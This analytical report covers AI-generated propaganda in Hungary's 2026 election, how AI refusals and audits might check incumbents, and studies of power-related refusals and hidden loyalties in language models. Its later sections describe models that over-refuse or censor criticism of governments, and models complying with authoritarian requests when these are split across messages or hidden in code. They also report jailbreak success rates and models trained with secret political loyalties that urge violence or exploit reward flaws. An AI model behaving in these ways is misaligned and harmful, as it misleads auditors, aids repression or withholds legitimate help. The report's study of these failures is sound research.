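| December 2025 | A "TISZA Santa Claus" bringing a family harmful gifts | NEM | 17 million |
| 4 February 2026 | Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, giving Magyar orders by phone | Viktor Orbán, then NEM | 1.8 million and 3.7 million |
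| 18–19 February 2026 | A girl waiting for her father, a soldier whose captors execute him | Fidesz's Budapest branch, then the national party | 700,000 and 818,000 |

The National Resistance Movement (NEM) is a campaign group. Its owner, Bence Apáti, belongs to Megafon, an organisation of pro-Fidesz influencers, according to Telex's *The most dismal cases of the propaganda on Hungary's public television* (2026). One of NEM's founders stood for parliament on Fidesz's list, according to *The Endgame for Hungary*, a European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) brief that draws on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz.

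It is unclear who paid for these campaigns, and therefore whether they used state power. A Hungarian court ruled in 2022 that journalists could reasonably conclude that Megafon might have received public money, according to EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checkers. The ruling did not establish that Megafon had received public money.

Play counts exaggerate how many people saw a video. The Santa video had 17 million plays, but Facebook's ad archive shows that it reached at least 1.9 million people, still a lot in a country with 8.1 million registered voters. The advertising relied partly on repetition. Szakács, of the CEU Democracy Institute, writes that a company run by a Fidesz ally was the EU's largest buyer of political advertising on YouTube in the summer of 2025. YouTube and Facebook showed the company's AI videos attacking Magyar an estimated 650 million times, or about 80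 times for every registered voter.

Lakmusz found most of the AI content easy to recognise, and did not bother to debunk the phone call or the execution. Some videos were more deceptive. The pension video showed Magyar saying things that other people linked to his party had said. In October 2025 Fidesz's parliamentary group posted footage of a real rally, altered so that Magyar seemed to smash a cardboard figure of Orbán. The footage came from a talk show whose host had told viewers it was AI-generated. According to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up*, the group edited its version so that the host and guest seemed to be discussing a real event.

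Observers disagree about whether the videos had labels. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reports that the posts identified the phone call and execution videos as AI-generated. EDMO describes both as unlabelled. The most likely explanation is that the labels were easy to miss. EFCSN notes that creators often mentioned AI only at the end of a caption, where users see it only if they expand the caption. Telex found that Facebook's small AI label on one of Balázs Orbán's posts appeared in the mobile app but not in a web browser. Meta, which owns Facebook, decided that another AI video of Magyar needed no label, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*. The board dropped its review after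 the video was removed.

### How public television and the state used the same material

In September 2025 the news on M1, the public television news channel, included part of a NEM video in which an invented reporter interviewed an invented person about TISZA's supposed plan to raise taxes. M1 did not tell viewers that both were AI-generated. The tax story came from an anonymous article in Index, by then a pro-Fidesz news site. A court later ruled that Index had falsely attributed the document behind the story to TISZA's economic committee. Index published a clarification in May 2026, a month after the election. *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "TISZA programme" with promises such as a tax on pets, and that a tabloid about it went to every household despite a court ruling.

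The conscription story spread in a similar way. Fidesz's youth wing published a clip in which TISZA's defence expert, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, seemed to call for compulsory military service. The youth wing had cut the start of his sentence, where he said that the situation did not require conscription. NEM put the clip into its AI video of 31 October, and the government repeated the false quotation in a pamphlet sent to pensioners. AI made the video more vivid, but the misleading edit and the mailing did not require it.

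ODIHR measured the bias on television from 9 March. In M1's news, the government received about 43% of the airtime and Fidesz another 22%, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. TISZA received 29%, mostly in a negative tone. The government also used contact details that people had given when registering for state programmes to send them messages that echoed Fidesz's campaign. Legal remedies were weak. The highest fine for biased coverage on public media was less than 2 million forints (about €5,000), and the supreme court cut it to a sixth of that amount. When the supreme court found that public media had favoured Fidesz, the Constitutional Court annulled the rulings. In July 2026, under the new government, M1 went off the air for four hours and displayed an apology for years of lying.

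### The end of political advertising on Meta and Google

Fidesz had depended on paid advertising to reach voters online. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz-affiliated advertisers spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Meta's and Google's platforms, 87% of the Hungarian total, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026). These advertisers included government agencies, politicians, friendly media and proxies such as NEM. By early October, both companies had stopped accepting political advertising in the EU, saying that a new EU regulation on the transparency of such advertising would be too hard to comply with.

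Proxies partly got round the ban. NEM spent at least 24 million forints (€62,000) on political advertising in the first month. A new Facebook page called "Not Our War" placed 380 advertisements in one constituency, where the Fidesz candidate was the justice minister. Four AI videos from this page and a similar one were each played between 182,000 and 210,000 times, in a constituency with about 76,000 voters. Advertisers left out recognisable politicians, disguised messages as cartoons, or copied the look of small opposition parties to attack TISZA's candidates. Meta often removed an advertisement only after hundreds of thousands of people had seen it, and the advertiser could then place it again. Both Fidesz and opposition parties evaded the ban. EDMO cites a count of 457 political advertisements in the first six weeks of 2026 from Fidesz, TISZA and another opposition party, the Democratic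 Coalition.

These sums were small by earlier standards. Before the ban, Fidesz-affiliated advertisers spent about €1 million a month. NEM's €62,000 was about 6% of that, though other proxies were also spending. Political Capital concludes that most paid political advertising disappeared and that evasion did not make up for the loss.

Fidesz also tried to replace advertising with volunteers. Its "Fight Club", a private Facebook group with about 60,000 members, told members which posts to like and share, but the effect on reach was modest. Telex separately found about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that liked Fidesz politicians' posts. Between mid-January and mid-March, Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's.

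### How voters reacted to the AI videos

In late March 2026 the polling company Medián interviewed 1,000 adults for Political Capital. Of these, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed AI had generated or altered. Of that group, 52% had at times been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had believed one and later learned it was fake. Of all respondents, 90% considered using such videos in politics entirely unacceptable.

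Among TISZA supporters, 88% reported seeing AI videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of these videos. They may also have recognised fewer of the ones they saw, since they rated their own ability to spot them lower. The 37% excludes anyone who still believes a fake video, so the true share of people deceived could be higher.

People can dislike a method and still be influenced by it, so disapproval does not show that the videos failed. Measuring their effect would require comparing people who saw them with similar people who did not, and nobody seems to have done this. The videos may have hurt Fidesz's reputation. In a November 2025 Publicus Institute poll, 26% of undecided voters said Fidesz was using AI videos to mislead and 4% said TISZA was, according to Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election*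 (2025).

### Why Fidesz lost

The best-supported explanation is that voters had a credible alternative. TISZA won 30% in the European Parliament election of June 2024, about three months after it was formed. In a Medián poll a year later, 53% considered Magyar competent to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and more people expected TISZA to win (42%) than Fidesz (38%). Several smaller opposition parties then stood aside. Fidesz could still buy all the advertising it wanted when the poll was taken, so the advertising ban did not start the party's decline, though it may have stopped it from recovering.

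Discontent over living standards and corruption probably gave TISZA its chance to win. Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day* reports that frustration over corruption, public services and inflation was decisive. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) attributes the loss of Fidesz's majority to economic crises. These are observers' judgements, and experts disagree about how far the economy alone can explain the result. Teczár interviewed two of them for *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026). Ágnes Urbán, who directs the media watchdog Mérték, said that forecasts based on economic data had proved accurate and that researchers may have overestimated propaganda. Péter Krekó, who directs Political Capital, was more cautious because he knows of many cases in which disinformation outweighed the economy.

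Polls suggest that Fidesz's main message had become less persuasive. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. In Medián's March survey, 62% rejected Fidesz's claim that Kyiv and its Western partners wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting, while 78% of government supporters believed it. Part of that gap must reflect party loyalty, as TISZA voters will tend to reject whatever Fidesz says. Undecided voters are a better test. Among them, 46% said it was false that foreign governments and organisations controlled the opposition and 25% said it was true, according to Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal*. Even these answers could reflect distrust of the government rather than fatigue with its message.

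The evidence for the other two explanations is weaker. Magyar used leaks and inside knowledge to warn voters about smears before they appeared, and journalists did the same with reports of Russian interference. Political Capital argues that these warnings made the attacks less credible. Psychological experiments elsewhere support the idea, but nobody measured whether Hungarians who heard the warnings resisted the smears better.

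Political Capital also argues that Fidesz's leaders believed friendly pollsters, who kept reporting large Fidesz leads. The polls are on record, but the evidence that they misled the leaders comes mostly from what insiders said afterwards. One Fidesz politician said, "We deceived ourselves." Better polls would have shown the leaders that they were losing, but the party would still have lacked a message that worked.

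Urbán and Krekó have long criticised Orbán's media system, which Political Capital calls an "informational autocracy". Their explanations also reflect well on the journalists and experts who opposed that system. Medián's survey figures are less open to a charge of bias than the interpretation, because an independent pollster collected them.

### Elections that Fidesz won with similar tools

Fidesz came first in the European Parliament election of June 2024, less than two years before its defeat. It had largely the same captured media then, and it spent more on Meta and Google advertising than any other party in the EU. A party with these tools can therefore win or lose, but the comparison cannot show which change between the two elections made the difference. By 2026 Fidesz had lost that advertising and was using far more AI video, and TISZA had had two years to build an organisation. Voters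 could also remove the government in 2026, which they could not do in a European election.

In the 2022 parliamentary election, Fidesz campaigned on much the same warning about war and won 135 of 199 seats. Russia had invaded Ukraine weeks earlier, and Krekó says more than half of voters believed an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front. Urbán thinks the timing helped Fidesz a lot in 2022 and that fear cannot keep rising for four years. If so, the same propaganda helps an incumbent more when a real event makes it plausible.

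Fidesz lost the 2026 election despite captured media, state resources and large amounts of AI content, so these do not make an incumbent unbeatable, though they may still have moved votes. TISZA finished 19.5 points ahead on the domestic list, so Fidesz could have gained several points from its campaign and still lost. The videos could also have lost it votes. Political Capital suggests that the campaign had a significant impact, given that Fidesz still won 36%, but nobody knows what the party would have won without it.

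### Challengers use the same AI tools

Demény and colleagues identify the Democratic Coalition as the only significant opposition user of AI videos. In February 2026 Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the party, published six realistic videos in which fictional Hungarians living abroad said they would vote for Orbán or Fidesz, then laughed mockingly. The videos supported the party's campaign to end voting rights for Hungarians abroad and received between 141,000 and 330,000 views each. The party won no seats. A small party could evidently afford to make such videos, but it had no public broadcaster or government mailing list to spread them.

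Fake accounts also campaigned for both sides. TikTok told ODIHR that in 2025 it had removed three networks of fake accounts operating from Hungary, two of which favoured Fidesz and one TISZA. It did not say that either party ran them. In February 2026 it reported removing a network of 107 accounts in Hungary that criticised TISZA and a network of 45 accounts in Ukraine that attacked politicians including Orbán.

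Challengers elsewhere have been less restrained than TISZA. During the 2024 US campaign, Donald Trump, then out of office, reposted AI-generated images of Taylor Swift fans supporting him. Before Germany's 2025 election, the opposition party Alternative for Germany used AI videos to contrast immigrants with idealised blond Germans. One video, shared by the party's co-leader Alice Weidel, received more than 730,000 views.

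## Refusals built into AI models

When an AI system takes over the work of tax officers, clerks and analysts, fewer people are left who could refuse an improper order. Developers can restore part of this protection by building models that refuse such orders. A refusal here means a model turns down a request because of its training or the filters around it.

### How developers build a refusal

A developer writes rules for how its model should behave. People or other models then rate the model's answers to many sample requests, including harmful ones, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The model learns a tendency to decline certain requests rather than a list of banned topics, so it may refuse a request in one wording and fulfil it in another.

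The developer can also put filters around the model, which are separate programs that check each request or answer and can block it. Business customers can sometimes turn these filters off. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers accessed ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and disabled the services' extra safety filters. The developer's staff can also review everything an account has requested and ban the account. A ban can stop a project whose individual requests all looked harmless, but the user has usually had some help by then.

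*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction on the developer's servers affects only the developer's own service, while one trained into the model is part of every copy. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets its trained refusals but avoids the developer's filters and bans, and can retrain the model to refuse less.

Several developers have written rules about political power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's rule that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's rule that its models should not erode civic participation. In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic judges legitimacy by whether the process is fair, the power remains subject to checks, and the people involved act openly. It also compares Claude's refusals to those of soldiers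 and officials, whose cooperation power grabs have needed in the past. OpenAI's Model Spec also rules out mass surveillance, persecution and large-scale manipulation. xAI, which makes Grok, puts more weight on the customer's wishes and aims to "maximize" user control, according to the Oversight Board.

Anthropic's criteria are close to the test of whether a step depends on concealment or is hard to reverse. But a request rarely contains the facts needed to apply them, such as whether a judge approved the surveillance or whether an audit also covers the governing party's donors. All three companies also tell users not to break local laws, but this does little to restrain an incumbent whose party writes those laws.

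### The Dictatorship Eval

Written rules do not show how a model behaves. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, in March 2026, the Stanford University political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios inspired by historical authoritarian methods. For example, he asked the models to help build systems of mass surveillance and repression, or to spread disinformation. Some scenarios concerned AI companies rather than governments, including a request to use customer data to find and target a company's critics.

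The requests came at six levels of disguise. At the lowest, Hall stated the purpose outright. At others, Hall used euphemisms, spread the request over several messages, or placed it in a document. At the highest, the model received a routine coding task, but the surrounding code made the authoritarian purpose plain. Other language models scored each answer out of five, rotating so that none graded itself. A score of four or more meant the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

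Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall spread requests over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted all of them, Grok's resistance fell sharply, and DeepSeek complied every time. When the request was in a document, Claude resisted somewhat less often, while GPT-5.4 still resisted every time.

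In the tests behind these scores, GPT-5.4 declined to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify their organisers by facial recognition. Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". DeepSeek produced a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

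In the coding tasks, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 added a request limit to a system that flagged criticism of government officials. Claude sometimes completed the work while warning about its purpose, and in one rare case it refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities. A government gains little from a single change like GPT-5.4's, since a competent programmer could also make it. But a repressive system needs many such changes, and an agent that makes them all replaces the programmer who might have objected.

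Hall had not yet checked the automated scores against human raters. The test also covers only what an ordinary user gets from the public version of a model. A government official or company executive with special access might get more, as might a user who keeps trying different ways around a refusal. Anthropic staff commented on the project, which matters because Claude was among the best performers. However, Hall published every prompt and answer for others to check.

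The March results are already old. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had started using the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than earlier versions. Training on a test makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model may learn to recognise the scenarios without getting better at spotting abuse elsewhere, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers have not seen. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, which copies results from a July 2026 version of the test with unpublished scenarios, suggests that the newest models also refuse far more of the disguised coding work. But its figures are only a rough guide, because they contradict one another for at least one model.

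### Requests that mention no abuse

Hall stated the purpose of his direct requests, but an official has no reason to do that. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 short requests in which a user asks for help gaining power or reducing someone else's, without proposing any harmful or illegal method. They sent these to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese.

| What the user wants | Share of requests refused |
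|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from one individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The requests in the last two rows are also counted in the third. The models also refused requests set in government more often than average, so they seem somewhat sensitive to political power. The models did not refuse the remaining 59% of requests to take power from a society, but not all of these are failures, because taking power can be legitimate. For example, an opposition party that wins an election takes power from the government. When a request doesn't specify a method, a model has little basis for distinguishing a case like this from an abuse.

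Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% for the most permissive model to 35% for the strictest. The stricter models also refused more of the control requests that shifted nobody's power, such as requests to write dark fiction. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect general caution more than an understanding of politics. Across all the power requests combined, models refused somewhat more often when the user was already more powerful, which would work against incumbents. However, the effect was too weak to detect in any one type of request.

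The experiment measured only first answers, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning made refusals less common. The models also refused requests from AI agents more often than the same requests from humans. That could slow a government that passes work down a chain of agents, unless the agents pose as people.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

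In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the plan included spreading negative comments about Takaichi, accusing her of far-right leanings, and emailing complaints to politicians from accounts that posed as foreign residents.

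ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user had also used ChatGPT to edit regular reports on similar operations against Chinese dissidents. This ordinary office work helped the programme run, even though ChatGPT had refused to help plan one of its campaigns.

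The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own computers. One report named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight models, though OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used them. OpenAI banned the user's account and searched the internet for the campaign. It found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms, but few people had seen them. The campaign's most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four.

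The refusal probably does not explain this failure. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The wider programme did little better. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which had received over 300 shares or comments.

An elected government could switch to an open-weight model just as easily, but it would usually have more to fear from exposure. If an American company publishes the plans of an incumbent who depends on secrecy, the incumbent faces an election or an independent court, which Chinese police officers do not. A parliamentary inquiry or a prosecutor might also obtain the developer's records. The Chinese programme could put hundreds of people on the work, but an elected government that recruited so many would increase the risk that one of them would talk. However, an American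 administration could put pressure on OpenAI, while the Chinese police had no authority over it.

### Ordinary tasks and lawful-looking requests

Most projects for entrenching an incumbent consist of tasks that models perform for legitimate customers every day. These examples are hypothetical:

| Project | Request that reveals the purpose | Ordinary request that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a rival's campaign | Find something damaging in an opposition leader's private messages | Summarise these transcripts and list the people they mention |
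| Selective tax audits | Find a reason to audit opposition donors | Check these 2,000 tax returns for mistakes |
| Filling captured news sites | Make government propaganda look like independent reporting | Adapt this article for readers in another town |
| Creating fake supporters | Write comments that pose as independent citizens | Suggest 50 short replies to this post |

A model that refused everything in the last column would be useless to auditors, journalists and most offices. ChatGPT wrote large numbers of comments for High Five, a campaign that praised President Marcos of the Philippines. A ten-word comment seldom reveals that it is part of a campaign. The developer is more likely to notice the pattern across many requests than the model is to recognise it in one, so account bans matter.

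Requests from a government also tend to come with a lawful explanation. Hall gives the example of an official who asks a model to "optimize citizen engagement scoring". This could be routine administration or part of a system of repression, depending on facts that the model does not have. Some abuses are legal, so an AI system that refused only illegal orders would help a government whose parliament had legalised the abuse. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) includes lawful orders that would concentrate power within a country among the difficult cases.

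Broader refusals can also undermine democracy, because a developer that blocked every policy it considered dangerous would be taking decisions that voters elected officials to make. But a model that obeys any official instruction gives the incumbent a workforce that never objects. Hall reports both positions and wants models to become better at recognising what they are helping to build, while laws, contracts and democratic institutions determine what should be done about it.

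This division of responsibility works best where a request contains clear evidence of abuse. If an official asks for a list of opposition supporters to remove from the voter roll, no plausible context makes the request acceptable, and a refusal takes no legitimate power away from the government. A request to check the roll for errors is different, because the abuse may lie only in the official's choice of districts.

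### Whether refusals matter if another model will comply

A government needs only one model that will do the work. Suppose it tries a request on ten models, each of which refuses 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Developers train their models in similar ways, so real models are not independent and the chance could be lower. But a government that knows of a permissive model does not have to rely on chance. DeepSeek V3.2, which complied with most of Hall's direct requests, is open-weight, so the government could run it on its own computers.

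Even a strict open-weight model offers limited protection, since users can attack its refusals as often as they like without risking a ban. Testers attacked models' refusals using 585 politically sensitive prompts, which covered 34 countries and subjects such as propaganda, surveillance and political manipulation. Against Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old open-weight model, up to 97% or 98% of attempts succeeded in some categories. The tested models were particularly weak on prompts about Latin America, the United States and Britain, so being a democracy did not ensure that a country was better protected. Free Systems argues that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always find a way round a model's safeguards.

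Refusals can still hinder an incumbent who is able to switch to an open-weight model. The delay can matter when an election is two weeks away, and the substitute may be worse, since open-weight models lag behind the frontier. How much worse depends on the task. Older models already write convincing short comments, so a refusal hardly affects a network of fake supporters. A weaker model would be a bigger handicap for an agent that has to link several government databases and work without supervision for days. That handicap shrinks as open-weight models improve, so the protection is temporary.

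A refused request can also leave evidence. The user in the Takaichi case revealed the plan to OpenAI by asking for help with it. A similar request from a minister's office could later show what the office intended, even if another model did the work. However, the best evidence in the Takaichi case came from status reports that the user brought to ChatGPT after the refusal. If the user had moved entirely to a local model, OpenAI would have seen the plan but not its execution. Refusing or banning a user early therefore limits how much a developer helps a covert campaign, but it may also keep the developer from seeing enough to expose it.

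A model's refusal is also weaker than an official's in one respect, because the model normally does nothing beyond refusing. IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters refused to audit a list of Nixon's opponents and later gave the list to Congress. If a model refuses a similar request, the official who made it can delete the conversation. Whether anyone else learns of the request then depends on who keeps the records and who may read them.

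### Refusals that favour incumbents

Models can also refuse to help a government's critics. In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models for flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments in ten places. Five enforce laws against such criticism: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

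The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. An Australian who asked for a flyer for a protest against the Saudi government would therefore have been more likely to be refused than one who asked for a flyer for a protest against the British government. Models also refused flyers more often than poems, so the restriction was stronger for text that could help people assemble.

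The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive group | Refused, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Turkey is the most relevant case for elected governments because it still holds contested elections. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising President Erdoğan, on the stated grounds that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump. Llama and Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five about Erdoğan, so a Turkish opposition group could have got its flyer by changing models, just as a government can look for a model that complies.

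Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, so restrictive laws do not fully explain the pattern. The models may have learned from their training data that certain places are politically sensitive, or developers may have made them cautious about legal risk and users' safety. The Oversight Board could not separate these causes. It used few prompts, all in English, and tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots that most people use. Some of the models were already well behind the frontier.

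Experiments that change only the country in a request give better evidence that refusals can follow a government's interests. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. Their refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and they refused to help with some peaceful campaigns that supported the government.

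This matches research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress material that could bring people together. Chinese rules also require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. Liu and colleagues do not claim that these rules caused the refusals, which could also come from training data or developers' own choices. In their broader comparison of four Chinese and four American models, the gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

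A model that refuses a political request may have a good reason to decline, or it may be censoring the topic. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to tell the two apart by removing the contentious part of a request and asking only whether the model could answer questions about the topic. If it still refused, they counted the refusal as censorship. Most of the seven models they tested still refused at least sometimes. In one example, Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, refused to explain how Taiwan could strengthen its claim to sovereignty but gave similar advice on how France could challenge the European Union.

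An elected incumbent could exploit AI refusals without asking developers for propaganda. A law against insulting officials, or a vague duty to prevent unrest, might lead a cautious developer to train its model to refuse requests for criticism of the government. Each refusal would hinder a protester only slightly, because people can write their own flyers. Refusals would do more harm to a small opposition group that relies on AI in place of paid staff, while the governing party could still use its press office.

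Users have trouble recognising such influence because models don't reliably explain their own refusals, as Claude's claim about political figures shows. The Oversight Board therefore wants companies to publish the government requests they receive and to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has affected an answer.

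## Audits of models and of government use

Models don't normally report improper requests, so outsiders usually learn of an abuse only if someone examines the system. An audit is an examination of a model, or of how a government uses it, by someone other than its operator. Auditors can search the model for a hidden bias, read the records of what officials asked it to do, or test the answers the public receives. A model with no political bias can still summarise an opposition leader's stolen messages, so a government could pass an audit of its model and fail an audit of its records.

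### Searching a model for a hidden loyalty

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an orientation that someone deliberately gives a model so that it advances a particular person's or organisation's interests without its users or auditors knowing. The nearest real case it describes is Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. Public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with a loyalty that a developer admits to, as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out, but they can't deal with a secret one until someone finds it.

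An auditor can question the model, inspect its internal calculations, or search its training data. For a commercial model, only the developer can give access to the internals and the data. Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden aim in a model and another group tries to find it.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, three of the four human teams found the model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The most important tools were inspection of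 the model's internals and a search of its training data, neither of which ordinary customers have. Anthropic developed the agents on this game, so they may do worse on others.

For a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right, which is a generous standard.

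| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote many varied texts for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushed the suspect model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool made results worse because models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest models, which were trained on documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which were trained on example conversations and had stricter training against confessing.

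Looking inside the model was a key advantage in Anthropic's game, but in AuditBench the best results came from asking better questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, also reports that current tools for examining them give AI auditors no clear gain. These results don't show how well auditors would detect a real loyalty. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A loyalty ordered by an incumbent would also be planted, but whoever planted it would have more reason than researchers do to hide it.

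### A model loyal to one politician

In the experiment closest to this situation, Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) trained open-weight models of three sizes to favour one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, and otherwise behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

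Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways, giving the auditor more information each time. The auditor first knew only that models can have hidden aims, then that they can have secret loyalties, then what triggered this particular loyalty. In these three stages, none of each model's 450 replies revealed the loyalty. When the auditor knew which politician to ask about, but not the trigger, direct questions exposed it in 10% to 17% of replies.

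Those rates are low for a single question, but an auditor can ask many. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, the probability that 30 questions expose it at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. An auditor who suspects an incumbent can also try that incumbent's name first. Real audits would be harder than this calculation implies, because Lamerton and Roger knew what a loyal answer looked like when they checked the replies. Also, when they mixed the planted conversations into more ordinary data, direct questions exposed the loyalty in at most one reply in 30.

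Searching the training data worked better. A language model rated how worrying 100 random conversations from each dataset were. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven that got the top rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three that got the top rating was planted, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But the planted conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker could use data that looks innocent.

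Even a perfect model audit covers only the version the auditor examined. A ministry could later install another model or add partisan instructions. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data* therefore combines audits with measures that prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt. An auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the approved files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them) and later check that the ministry still runs the same files. This check would not catch an official who gives an approved model an improper task.

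### Inspecting what a government asked for

To catch an official who misuses an AI system, an inspector needs records of who used it, when, on whose data, with what instructions and under what legal approval. The inspector then compares each request with the purpose that a judge or minister approved. Italy has tried this kind of inspection with spyware, and an AI system that searches intercepted messages could keep similar records.

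On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned seven Italian users that someone had attacked their phones with Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon Solutions. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage. COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, questioned Paragon, WhatsApp's owner Meta, Citizen Lab, and the heads of both Italian intelligence agencies. On 7 May its members went to the Rome prosecutor general's office and read every surveillance approval for the people under review. The same day they visited both agencies and searched the spyware's database and audit log themselves, according to COPASIR's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025).

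Each officer had to log in with a name and password, and the system recorded every operation. The agencies could delete the data they had collected but, according to the committee, could not alter the audit log. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) disputes that claim. The log was on the agencies' own servers, so someone with enough access could have changed it, and 96 days passed between WhatsApp's warning and the committee's visit. The group argues that only an independent forensic examination could show that the log was intact.

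COPASIR confirmed that the agencies had used Graphite on migration activists, but found that they had followed the law and had not targeted Cancellato. In March 2026 prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone at the same time as those of two activists, according to Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2026) in *The Guardian*. The government denies any involvement in his case. Either another Paragon customer was responsible or the committee's inspection missed something. In Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026), the researcher John Scott-Railton asks why earlier official inquiries had not confirmed the attack.

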